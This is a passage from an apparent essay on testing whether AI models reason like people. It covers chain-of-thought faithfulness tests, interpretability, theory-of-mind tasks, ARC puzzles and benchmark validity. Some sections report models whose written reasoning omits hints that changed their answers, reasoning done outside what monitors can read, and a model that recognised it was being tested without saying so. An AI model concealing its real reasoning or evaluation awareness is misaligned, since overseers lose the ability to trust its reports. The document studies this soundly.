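It is harder to decide whether the episode counts against human-likeness. The model did not use column addition, but people adding in their heads do not always use it either. People also misreport their methods. Participants in Sternberg's experiments had no sense of searching through the letters they had memorised, and Pylyshyn warned that people who think aloud sometimes make up reasons afterwards.

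People and the model may still differ in what they get wrong. Sternberg's participants were unaware of a process that took a fraction of a second, whereas the model described a deliberate procedure that it had not carried out. Adults who add on paper can usually say correctly whether they carried a 1, but adults who add 36 and 59 quickly in their heads might well say they carried the 1 too, as taught in school, whatever they actually did. To find out, a tester would have to ask people the same question and check their answers against other evidence, such as how much longer they take when a sum involves a carry.

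The episode counts clearly against using a model's explanations as evidence of its process. A tester who followed Johnson-Laird and Ragni's procedure and asked the program to explain its reasoning would have heard it describe carrying just as a person would.

### Testing written reasoning for faithfulness

Each word a reasoning model writes depends on the text so far, so reasoning written before an answer can help produce that answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. Testers still have to find out how faithful the written reasoning is, meaning how closely it reflects the process that produced the answer.

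In a common faithfulness test, the tester gives the model each question with and without a hint, and picks out the cases in which the hint changed the answer. The faithfulness rate is the proportion of these cases in which the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint. If hints change 40 answers and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of those cases, the rate is 25%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an influential version of this test by Chen and colleagues (2025). They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. The hints included suggested answers, visual patterns and clues in a question's metadata. When hints influenced their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful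 reasoning, so a detailed explanation may still be unfaithful. When training led a model to exploit hints more often, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 models whose parameters are public. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of the runs with a hint. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's training than on its size. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and hints that suggested the answer the user wanted (53.9%).

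These percentages are inexact because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. That conclusion seems too strong, since final answers are often short summaries that omit most of the reasoning, and a keyword can appear without any admission that the hint mattered.

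A tester can also look for unfaithful reasoning without hints, by asking two questions that cannot both be answered yes, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether it is shorter. If a model answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, it probably did not reach both answers by those arguments. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary benchmark questions without hints, and found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models but not entirely faithful.

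Testers can also alter the written reasoning itself, using the same logic as the Texas experiment. Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether its answer changed. If the answer stays the same however badly the tester corrupts the reasoning, the model probably did not depend on it. They found that models depended on their reasoning much more on some tasks than on others.

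*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) mentions an objection from Parcalabescu and Frank that faithfulness tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works internally. The objection holds when a model passes, because its written reasoning can mention a hint and still misdescribe everything else the model did. But a failure can be informative even if no one examines the model's internals. If adding a hint reliably changes the answer and the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning omits something that affected the result. Richardson and colleagues reasonably call written reasoning a partial and unreliable record of the process, which can't establish strong equivalence by itself.

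These rates don't show that models are less candid than people. To compare the two, researchers would have to give people the same questions and hints and ask them to write down their reasoning.

The newest models may also do more reasoning than they write down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes the length of written reasoning a poorer substitute for response time, because a model may do more of its reasoning before it writes anything.

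Researchers have begun to translate this unwritten activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe a model's internal activity in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model had recognised that it was being tested but had not written this down. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

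### Grading the steps

In process supervision, a grader marks each step of a written solution right or wrong, instead of marking only the final answer. Despite its name, this is different from a test of process. Lightman and colleagues found that training with step-by-step marks improved mathematical reasoning more than training with marks for final answers alone.

Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 shows why correct steps are not evidence of faithfulness. It said that 6 + 9 = 15, that the 1 carries, and that 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. A grader would give every step full marks, although the model used none of them to get its answer. A child who forgot to carry the 1, wrote 85 and showed the working would lose marks, even though the working faithfully recorded the method used.

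Grading a model's written steps is a performance-based test, because the steps are part of the model's output. It can still expose a right answer reached through an invalid argument, which grading only the final answer would miss. It provides evidence about the model's process only when a tester has separately shown that the answer depends on the written steps, for example by changing one step and checking whether the answer changes. The same applies when a tester asks a model to state the rule it used to solve an abstract puzzle.

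### How far internal tests reach

Researchers have found mechanisms for only a small part of what models do. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their diagrams for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases, they say, the diagrams capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The network of features reproduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity with an error of 21.7%. The method also took as given which earlier words the model attended to, so it could not explain how the model computed that attention.

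Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of networks. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey described a shift over the past year towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons given include the need to catch and explain unwanted behaviour in current models. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Millière wants claims about intelligence to rest on mechanisms, but mechanistic evidence is not yet available for most abilities.

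Any description of a mechanism also depends on which parts the researcher chooses. Lindsey and colleagues grouped features and labelled the groups by hand. Kantamneni and Tegmark described how language models add in terms of repeating patterns, like the hands of several clocks turning at different rates. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, treats the two accounts as broadly compatible but acknowledges that its features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers should study the neurons themselves. Cammarata thinks neurons in early image networks looked incomprehensible mainly because of fixable flaws in how people had designed and examined them.

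The choice of parts matters more for some conclusions than for others. Evidence that a model uses separate paths for size and last digit can help a tester judge whether it looks up whole sums, however those paths are divided into features. Establishing strong equivalence requires identifying the right steps and basic operations, so a dispute over the parts prevents a firm conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive studies of small networks in which many incompatible explanations fitted the same behaviour. More varied interventions can rule out some of them, just as new experiments rule out theories that fitted earlier behaviour equally well.

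Even a correct and complete description of a model's method can't show whether it matches the human one unless we also know how people do the task. Schools teach column addition, so there is at least one well-defined human method to compare with Claude's. Writing verse is a more typical case, because psychologists have no established algorithm for how people compose a couplet. Some poets presumably choose a rhyme first, and others find one as they write. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a line ending in "grab it" and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the next line, which it ended with "rabbit". Altering these features changed how the line ended. The researchers found such planning in about half of the poems they examined. A tester can therefore report that the model sometimes plans its rhymes, but not whether it plans them as people do.

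## Right answers by disputed methods: theory of mind and abstract puzzles

Researchers don't agree on how people work out what a friend believes or spot the rule behind a pattern of coloured squares. They have still tested language models on both abilities, by scoring the models' answers and by looking for evidence of how the models reached them. The two approaches have often led to opposite conclusions.

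### Sally, Anne and the bag of popcorn

Psychologists have used the Sally-Anne task to test children's theory of mind since 1985. In the version that Hu and colleagues describe, Sally puts a sandwich on a table and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it under the couch. The tester asks where the sandwich is and where Sally will look for it when she returns. A child who answers "under the couch" and then "on the table" has distinguished where the sandwich is from where Sally believes it is. The question about the real location matters because a child who missed the move would also expect Sally to look on the table.

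In a 2024 study, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave 11 language models tasks of this kind. In some tasks, an object was moved while a character was away. In others, a container had a misleading label, such as a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate", and the model had to say what a character who had read the label would think was inside. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models by itself or the classic tasks do not measure it.

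Tomer Ullman had already shown in 2023 that small changes to such stories could make models fail. In one altered story, the popcorn bag is made of transparent plastic. Sam, the character who finds it, can see the popcorn, so the label should not fool her. Models that had solved the original story still predicted that she would expect chocolate.

These results are out of date, and newer models solve the basic task easily. In an experiment published in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), five OpenAI models estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers after someone had moved an object in her absence. GPT-5 assigned a probability of about 100% to the container where she had left the object, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. GPT-4o assigned that container only 43% when the story omitted the object's new location,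 and about 77% when the story included it.

GPT-5's answers also differ from people's. When adults know where the object really is, this knowledge tends to affect their estimate of where the character will look, an effect called the "curse of knowledge." GPT-5 showed no such effect. It performed at least at human level, but a system with a slight bias would have given more human-like answers.

### Why the two camps disagree

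Hu and colleagues think the dispute over theory of mind lasted because the two sides were testing different things. Researchers who credited models with the ability mostly showed that the models' answers matched people's, while those who denied it used altered stories to argue that the models computed their answers differently. Both could be right, since a model can match people's answers on the standard stories while using a different method to reach them.

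Kosinski's two alternatives leave out the possibility that a language model might pass the Sally-Anne task by a method children don't use, much as a robot programmed to react to a red dot passes the mirror test. Its success would then show neither that the model has theory of mind nor that the task fails to measure it in children.

A model can reach the right answer without considering anyone's beliefs. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. Testers can detect this by changing the story so that the fork starts in the bedroom and checking whether the model still answers "kitchen."

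The transparent bag is a less clean test because the solver must also know what transparency is and combine this with what Sam reads, so it could fail without having any trouble with beliefs. People also score lower on such altered stories, although the models did significantly worse. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend control conditions that test the extra demands separately. For the bag story, a tester could ask whether Sam can see the popcorn, without mentioning what she thinks.

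Putting a scene into words creates another difficulty. A child watching a puppet show isn't told that Sam cannot taste what is in the bag. A reader who is told this may wonder why the writer mentioned it and conclude that the label must matter. An altered story can mislead a solver that reasons about the writer's intentions, which is itself a use of theory of mind.

### A test for a causal model of minds

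Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested the model's computation without assuming that it must match the human one. They define a theory of mind as a causal model in which beliefs, desires and costs produce actions. It should combine these causes systematically (coherence), work in different settings (abstractness), and give predictions that fit with its own explanations (consistency). A system could meet the last two conditions even if people disagreed with all its predictions.

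In their first setting, ContainerWorld, Jason stands beside a closed box, and a covered basket sits about 50 steps away in the opposite corner of the room. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, and his beliefs about the contents may be wrong. He likes apples, oranges or both. The 9 combinations of actual contents, 9 of beliefs and 3 of desires give 243 versions of the story. The researchers asked GPT-4o which container Jason would open and recorded the probability it gave to each answer.

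The actual contents should make no difference, because Jason acts on what he believes. That leaves 27 combinations of beliefs and desires. He has reason to cross the room only if he likes just one fruit, thinks the box contains only the other, and thinks the basket contains some of the fruit he likes. This is true in 4 of the 27 combinations, so a system that always answered "box" would be right 85% of the time. To account for this, Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o with several rule-based models, including one that always answers "box". GPT-4o agreed best with the full model, which uses beliefs, desires and the effort of crossing the room. On this evidence alone, GPT-4o appeared to have a coherent theory of mind.

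The second setting, MovieWorld, has the same structure, with genres in place of fruit and waiting in place of walking. Someone at a foreign film festival chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. The films are action, romance or both. The full model again matched GPT-4o's answers best, though less closely than in the first setting. The researchers then compared how GPT-4o answered matching questions in the two settings.

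| What GPT-4o had to infer | Correlation between the two worlds |
|---|---|
| The action | 0.48 |
| Beliefs | 0.78 |
| Desires | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |

Muchovej and colleagues expected a system with an abstract model of minds to show correlations near 1 between the two worlds. That standard is a little too strict, because the worlds are not quite equivalent. Jason can take an apple from a mixed box and leave the oranges, but a filmgoer who hates action can't leave out half of an action-romance, and might sensibly wait for a pure romance. Two of the 27 combinations have this form. A perfectly coherent reasoner who predicted waiting in those two cases would have a correlation of about 0.78 between the worlds for predicted actions. GPT-4o's 0.48 is still well below that.

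The consistency test is the most original part of the study. It uses Bayes' rule to turn a system's predictions into the explanations it ought to give:

P(belief | action, desire) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief)

Suppose Jason likes only apples and walks to the basket. The full model predicts this walk for only two of the nine possible pairs of beliefs. In both, he thinks the box contains only oranges and the basket contains apples, either alone or with oranges. If all nine pairs were equally likely at the start, each of these two now has a probability of one half. If a system makes the same predictions but infers some other belief, its inference is inconsistent with its predictions.

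Muchovej and colleagues calculated which beliefs and desires GPT-4o's own predictions implied and compared them with the ones it inferred when asked directly. A more lenient check required only that the inferred mental state would lead GPT-4o to predict the action it was explaining. GPT-4o fell short on both measures in both worlds. Neither check uses human answers, so a defender can't dismiss the failure as anthropocentric bias.

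The researchers ran these tests in November 2024, using only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They expected other language models to perform similarly, but a result from a single old model is weak support for that. GPT-5's success with the moved object doesn't refute their expectation, because a system can solve every false-belief story and still give explanations that clash with its predictions. Testers would need to check both directions of inference to find out whether a newer model has a consistent theory of mind.

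### Chollet's definition and a small puzzle

GPT-4o did better in one setting than across two, which suggests a difference between having a skill and being able to extend it. The computer scientist François Chollet based his definition of intelligence on a similar difference. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, taking into account what a system already knows and how much experience it needs. A chess program that has trained on millions of games may beat everyone, but a person who plays decently after twenty games has acquired the skill far more efficiently. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs Chollet's tests, accordingly defines artificial general intelligence in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

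Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a set of puzzles made from coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules rely on ideas that Chollet expected nearly everyone to have, such as objects, small numbers and basic geometry. Each puzzle has a different rule, so that memorised answers should not help.

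People see colours, but testers usually give language models a number for each colour. The small puzzle below resembles one from ConceptARC, a simpler set of puzzles based on the same ideas.

| | Input | As numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | red, red, grey, red, red | 2 2 5 2 2 | grey (5) |
| Example | blue, yellow, orange | 1 4 7 | yellow (4) |
| Test | green, magenta, cyan | 3 6 8 | ? |

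Most people would say the output is the middle square, so the answer is magenta. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different rule for the original ConceptARC puzzle. Its rule takes the numbers that appear least often and picks the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. In the table, this rule picks 5 from the first example because 5 appears once. It picks 4 from the second, where every number appears once and 4 is the second smallest. For the test it picks 6, which is magenta, the correct answer.

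If the last square of the test is changed from cyan to red, the row becomes 3 6 2. The middle square is still magenta, and a person would hardly notice the difference. But the second smallest number is now 3, so Claude's rule gives green. Accuracy on the original test can't distinguish the two rules because both give magenta there, but changing this one colour makes their answers differ.

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, have risen quickly. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 by November 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. On a somewhat easier public set, a larger sample of people averaged 64%.

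### Rules behind the right answers

ConceptARC has 480 test grids covering 16concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "top and bottom". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reported an accuracy of 25% for GPT-4 and 91% for people. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored slightly above people's first-attempt accuracy of 73%.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested whether models get these puzzles right for the intended reason. They had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 produce the grid and state the rule, then compared the rules with those people had written in an earlier experiment. They sorted the rules by hand into intended, unintended and wrong. An intended rule captures the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits the examples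 in some other way, as Claude's "second smallest" does. A wrong rule doesn't fit the examples, though it may still happen to produce the right grid.

The table shows how often each solver got the grid right and what kinds of rule it gave with its right answers. The models received the puzzles as numbers and could run Python code.

| Solver | Grids right | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule |
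|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

People reached right answers through wrong rules nearly as often as the models did. People and models differed mostly in their use of unintended rules, which were more than five times as common for o3 as for people. However, the human percentages leave out the 19% of people's right answers for which the team had no clear rule to classify. If all of those answers had rested on unintended rules, people would have looked much like o3. That seems very unlikely, but the excluded answers make the size of the gap uncertain.

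The comparison also lacks measurement invariance, because people saw the puzzles as pictures rather than numbers. Many of the models' unintended rules relied on the size of the numbers that stood for colours, which people could not see. Nobody has checked whether people would use the same rules if they were given the numbers. Beger and colleagues reply that they are questioning the inference from a high score to human-like abstraction, which fails whatever people would do with numbers. The reply is sound, but it means that the study is better evidence about what the numerical version of the test measures than about a deep difference between people and models.

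An unintended rule can still be a good one. For a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini checked whether a square touched a black region that reached the edge of the grid. A mathematician might well define "outside" in a similar way, and the rule would work for many new shapes. Claude identified the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping shapes as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. That happened to work in the examples, but it would fail if a sparse shape lay on top. Beger and colleagues put both rules in the same category. A tester who accepts more than one process would want to separate them, because only the second leaves out what makes the answer correct.

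When the models received pictures instead of numbers, their accuracy fell much more than their ability to state the intended rule. o3 got 29.2% of the grids right and stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Gemini got 5.8% right and stated the intended rule for 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object in slightly the wrong place. Accuracy therefore overestimated the models' grasp of the concepts when they received numbers and underestimated it when they received pictures.

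This analysis depends on whether models used the rules they stated. Beger and colleagues found that a model's rule matched its grid more than 90% of the time, even when the grid was wrong. A match with a right answer proves little, since Claude's schoolbook account of carrying the 1 also matched its correct sum. But if a model states a peculiar rule and then makes exactly the mistake that the rule predicts, it probably used something like that rule. When the team ran 48 of the test grids three times, the rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55% of cases, so the percentages in the table describe tendencies rather than fixed methods.

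### New symbols and new puzzles

If a model relies on the sizes of the numbers that stand for colours, replacing those numbers with symbols should lower its accuracy. Beger and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.2 on the public ARC puzzles, writing "!" for 0, "?" for 1 and so on. Accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from 22.5% to 17% and from 23% to 13%.

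The team regards these results as preliminary and suggests that models have overfitted to the usual numbers through training on ARC puzzles. ARC-AGI-3's designers found other evidence of such training when Gemini 3 referred to "Green (3)" in its reasoning, although nobody had told it which colour the number stood for. But grids of punctuation may also be harder for a model to read, just as the transparent bag adds a demand unrelated to belief. And GPT-5.2 kept more than four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so most of its success did not depend on the familiar digits.

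Another approach is to test each rule on more grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, compared with three in ConceptARC. They tested models with public parameters. The most accurate, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but no model got all ten right on more than 24% of the puzzles.

Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to apply a rule consistently, but it also suggests that they sometimes find one. If a solver had a 63% chance on every grid, regardless of the puzzle, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. A figure near 24% suggests that the best model had a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partial rule, or none, for others, a difference that an average over single grids doesn't show.

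The researchers also looked at the models' internal activity. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produced similar activity even when they looked quite different. The activity was much less similar for puzzles that shared a concept, such as "inside and outside". The models had evidently formed some abstractions that hold across puzzles, but these were mostly not the concepts that the designers used to organise the test. Finding an abstraction in a model's activity also doesn't establish that the model uses it to solve the puzzles.

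### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces single puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning, and then win a series of increasingly hard levels.

A system's score for a level is (h/a)², up to a limit slightly above the human standard, where a is the number of actions the system takes to complete the level and h, the human standard, is the median number among people who complete it. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human standard scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Ten people try each game, and the median excludes those who get stuck, so they do not make the standard easier. A game qualifies if at least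 two of the ten finish it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this criterion, not that a typical person can finish them all.

At ARC-AGI-3's release, no leading model scored above 0.5%. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of up to 99.9%. The result depended heavily on what the model could retain between moves. In the standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it writes for itself. In the other set-up, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and software condenses long histories.

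| Reasoning effort | Notes only (standard) | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The model did better at low effort with its reasoning kept than at maximum effort with notes alone. OpenAI had already complained about the test conditions when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official set-up at that time discarded the model's reasoning after every action. Keeping the reasoning, as OpenAI prefers, seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human players did not forget their reasoning after each move. ARC Prize defends the standard set-up because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and thinks a future AGI should succeed in it, but now reports results from both set-ups.

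At maximum effort with its reasoning kept, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Other models have since approached or passed its score. ARC Prize's results list, which doesn't separate the two set-ups, shows 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. The foundation had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, and acknowledges that it was wrong.

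Whether these models are also more efficient than people in Chollet's sense depends on which resources one counts. People were far more efficient by cost. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players less than $18 a game, including the bonus for finishing. Action counts also measure only the experience that a player gets during the test. A company could train a model on millions of similar games beforehand, and the model would then need fewer actions, so a low count could reflect either quick learning or prior training. *ARC-AGI-3* warns of such training and says it probably happened with the two earlier tests.

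### Why the count does not reveal the algorithm

A low action count rules out some processes. A player who tries keys at random will almost never finish a level, since the designers rejected levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 attempts. One who tries every possibility in turn will finish but score close to zero. To match people, a system has to draw conclusions from what it has seen and use them to choose its next move.

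Many processes can do that, because the rules count only moves that affect the game, not reasoning steps, calls to software or discarded plans. In a maze with a shortest route of 12 moves, one player might see the route at a glance, while another simulates a million routes and plays the best one. Both would be scored as using 12 actions, even though the second player searched by brute force, which the scoring was supposed to penalise.

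GPT-6 Astra did something similar in a separate experiment that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict where patrols would go. Human players had no such tools, and ARC Prize rightly attributes the results to the model and its tools together.

The model's notes are more informative than its score. In the standard set-up, it invented a shorthand for the games. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", records a planned series of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Notes like this suggest that the model represents a game as objects with properties and rules, and uses them to plan. The notes are all that it chooses to carry forward in this set-up, so they probably affect its later moves. A tester could check this by altering a note and seeing whether the next move changes accordingly.

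The order of the moves can also help show whether a model explores as people do. Two players who take the same number of actions might explore differently, with one testing each key once first and the other heading straight for a guessed goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays and reasoning records from two models that scored below 0.5%. A tester would have to compare such sequences with those of the human players. GPT-6 Astra took half as many actions as the human players on average, which is already a reason to doubt a close match.

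### Mitchell's advice on control experiments

Melanie Mitchell, who worked on the study of stated rules, argues that AI researchers should borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, because those psychologists can't assume their subjects think like adults. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she lists six principles. Testers should be aware of their tendency to see human qualities in other things, use control experiments to rule out other explanations, vary the test items, and be curious about mechanisms. They should also ask whether an unrelated difficulty is hiding an ability, and study failures as closely as successes.

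Her main example is Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s who answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Hans succeeded even when his trainer was absent, and an official study in 1904 declared his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans succeeded only when the questioner knew the answer and Hans could see their face. Tiny changes in the questioner's expression told him when to stop. More such sums would only have confirmed Hans's accuracy, but Pfungst discovered his method by changing conditions that should not matter to a horse that can add.

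Mitchell and Martha Lewis applied the same logic to language models. GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on problems such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Lewis and Mitchell restated the problems with a rearranged alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as on the original problems, but the GPT models did substantially worse.

A single control seldom settles a question, in infant research as elsewhere. In a 2007 experiment, babies preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. Critics noticed in 2012 that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scene, and found that babies chose whichever puppet appeared in the scene with bouncing. The original study's lead researcher disputed this in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell says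 such exchanges are rare in AI research. One reason may be that companies replace their models faster than critics can respond, as happened with GPT-4o.

A model's stated rules can help testers find controls faster. Pfungst had to guess which cues Hans was using, whereas a language model's explanation often includes a feature that a tester can change. To test Claude's rule about overlapping shapes, a tester could make a puzzle in which the bottom shape is the densest one. If Claude picks the wrong shape, the tester has confirmed the shortcut without relying on the model's explanation. If it picks the right one, its stated rule was incomplete or unfaithful, and the tester needs another hypothesis. The tester could also count how many examples the model needs before it gets the new puzzle right, which would measure how readily it can replace a rule that has stopped working.

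## What a pass supports about general intelligence

A tester who has ruled out shortcuts on one kind of puzzle knows that the model can solve that kind of puzzle. To conclude that the model has general intelligence, the tester must make three more inferences: from the test items to the ability they draw on, from that ability to other abilities, and from a range of abilities to general intelligence. Each inference can fail even when the earlier ones are sound.

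### From test items to general intelligence

Suppose a language model gets 95% on a law exam. The score is direct evidence only of how well the model answers those questions. It supports a claim about answering legal questions if the model would do about as well on new questions of the same kind. Even then, the model may be poor at other legal work, such as finding cases relevant to a client's dispute, and it may know no physics.

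*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) uses a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to explain why a test score can fit more than one description of a model's ability. Every emerald examined so far is green. Now call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before next year and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so the evidence fits both descriptions, but "green" implies that an emerald first examined next year will be green, while "grue" implies that it will be blue. Similarly, a law exam score fits both "can reason about law" and "can answer legal questions when the relevant text is on the page". More questions that supply the text can't show which description is right. The tester has to change that condition, for example by making the model find the text itself.

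This difference matters in practice. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools looked up real documents before answering. Reynolds reports that a later evaluation found that the tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

A stable average can also hide changes on individual questions. Reynolds cites a dataset in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In a typical comparison, the model's average score moved by 0.7 percentage points, but its scores on individual questions moved by an average of 6.8 points, some up and some down. Some of this movement may be randomness in the model's answers. But someone who needs the model for one kind of question can't tell from the average whether those answers got worse.

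Reynolds's main argument is that good evidence for each step does not always add up to good evidence for the conclusion. One study might show that a model answers exam questions well, and another that a law firm's memos contain few errors when lawyers check drafts from a product built on that model. Even if both studies are sound, together they don't show that the exam score predicts good memos, because the second study is about a product and its reviewers, and its result would stand even if the model had failed the exam.

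Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is the best evidence for inferring a general ability from several separate ones. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), analysed 591 models and found that a single factor accounted for 66% of the variation in their scores, compared with 40 to 50% in studies of people. They declined to call this factor artificial general intelligence, partly because their benchmarks were too similar to one another. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that such a factor might reflect only the models' size and amount of training data.

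The factor also seems to be changing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. According to Reynolds, the share in a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks was 92% for 2023 and 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived. A high score on one benchmark may therefore be weaker evidence of a new model's other abilities than it was of an older model's.

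Adding scores together also assumes that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. This does little harm in a summary, such as the percentage that Hendrycks and colleagues calculate. But in legal work, for example, skill at arithmetic does not make up for inventing a citation.

### The same score from a person and a machine

A child who correctly multiplies 20 pairs of two-digit numbers has probably learned a method that also works for three-digit numbers, but the table of 8,100 stored products contains no such method. The same score therefore supports different conclusions about children and tables, so the test lacks measurement invariance between them.

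Sühr and colleagues state the condition formally. A simple model of a test item is:

X = α + λξ + ε

X is the answer, ξ is the trait the item should measure, λ is how strongly the trait affects the answer, α is a baseline and ε is everything else. Measurement invariance requires that F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ), where F is the distribution of answers and g is the test-taker's group. This means that once a tester knows how much of the trait a test-taker has, learning whether the test-taker is a person or a machine should not change which answers the tester expects.

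Sühr and colleagues checked this by giving GPT-4 a standard personality questionnaire 100 times. One item, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, should depend mainly on open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, λ was 0.60, so open-mindedness accounted for 0.60² = 36% of the variation in answers. For GPT-4, λ was 0.25, so open-mindedness accounted for only about 6%. Neuroticism, a different trait, had almost the same effect on GPT-4's answers to this item (λ = 0.24).

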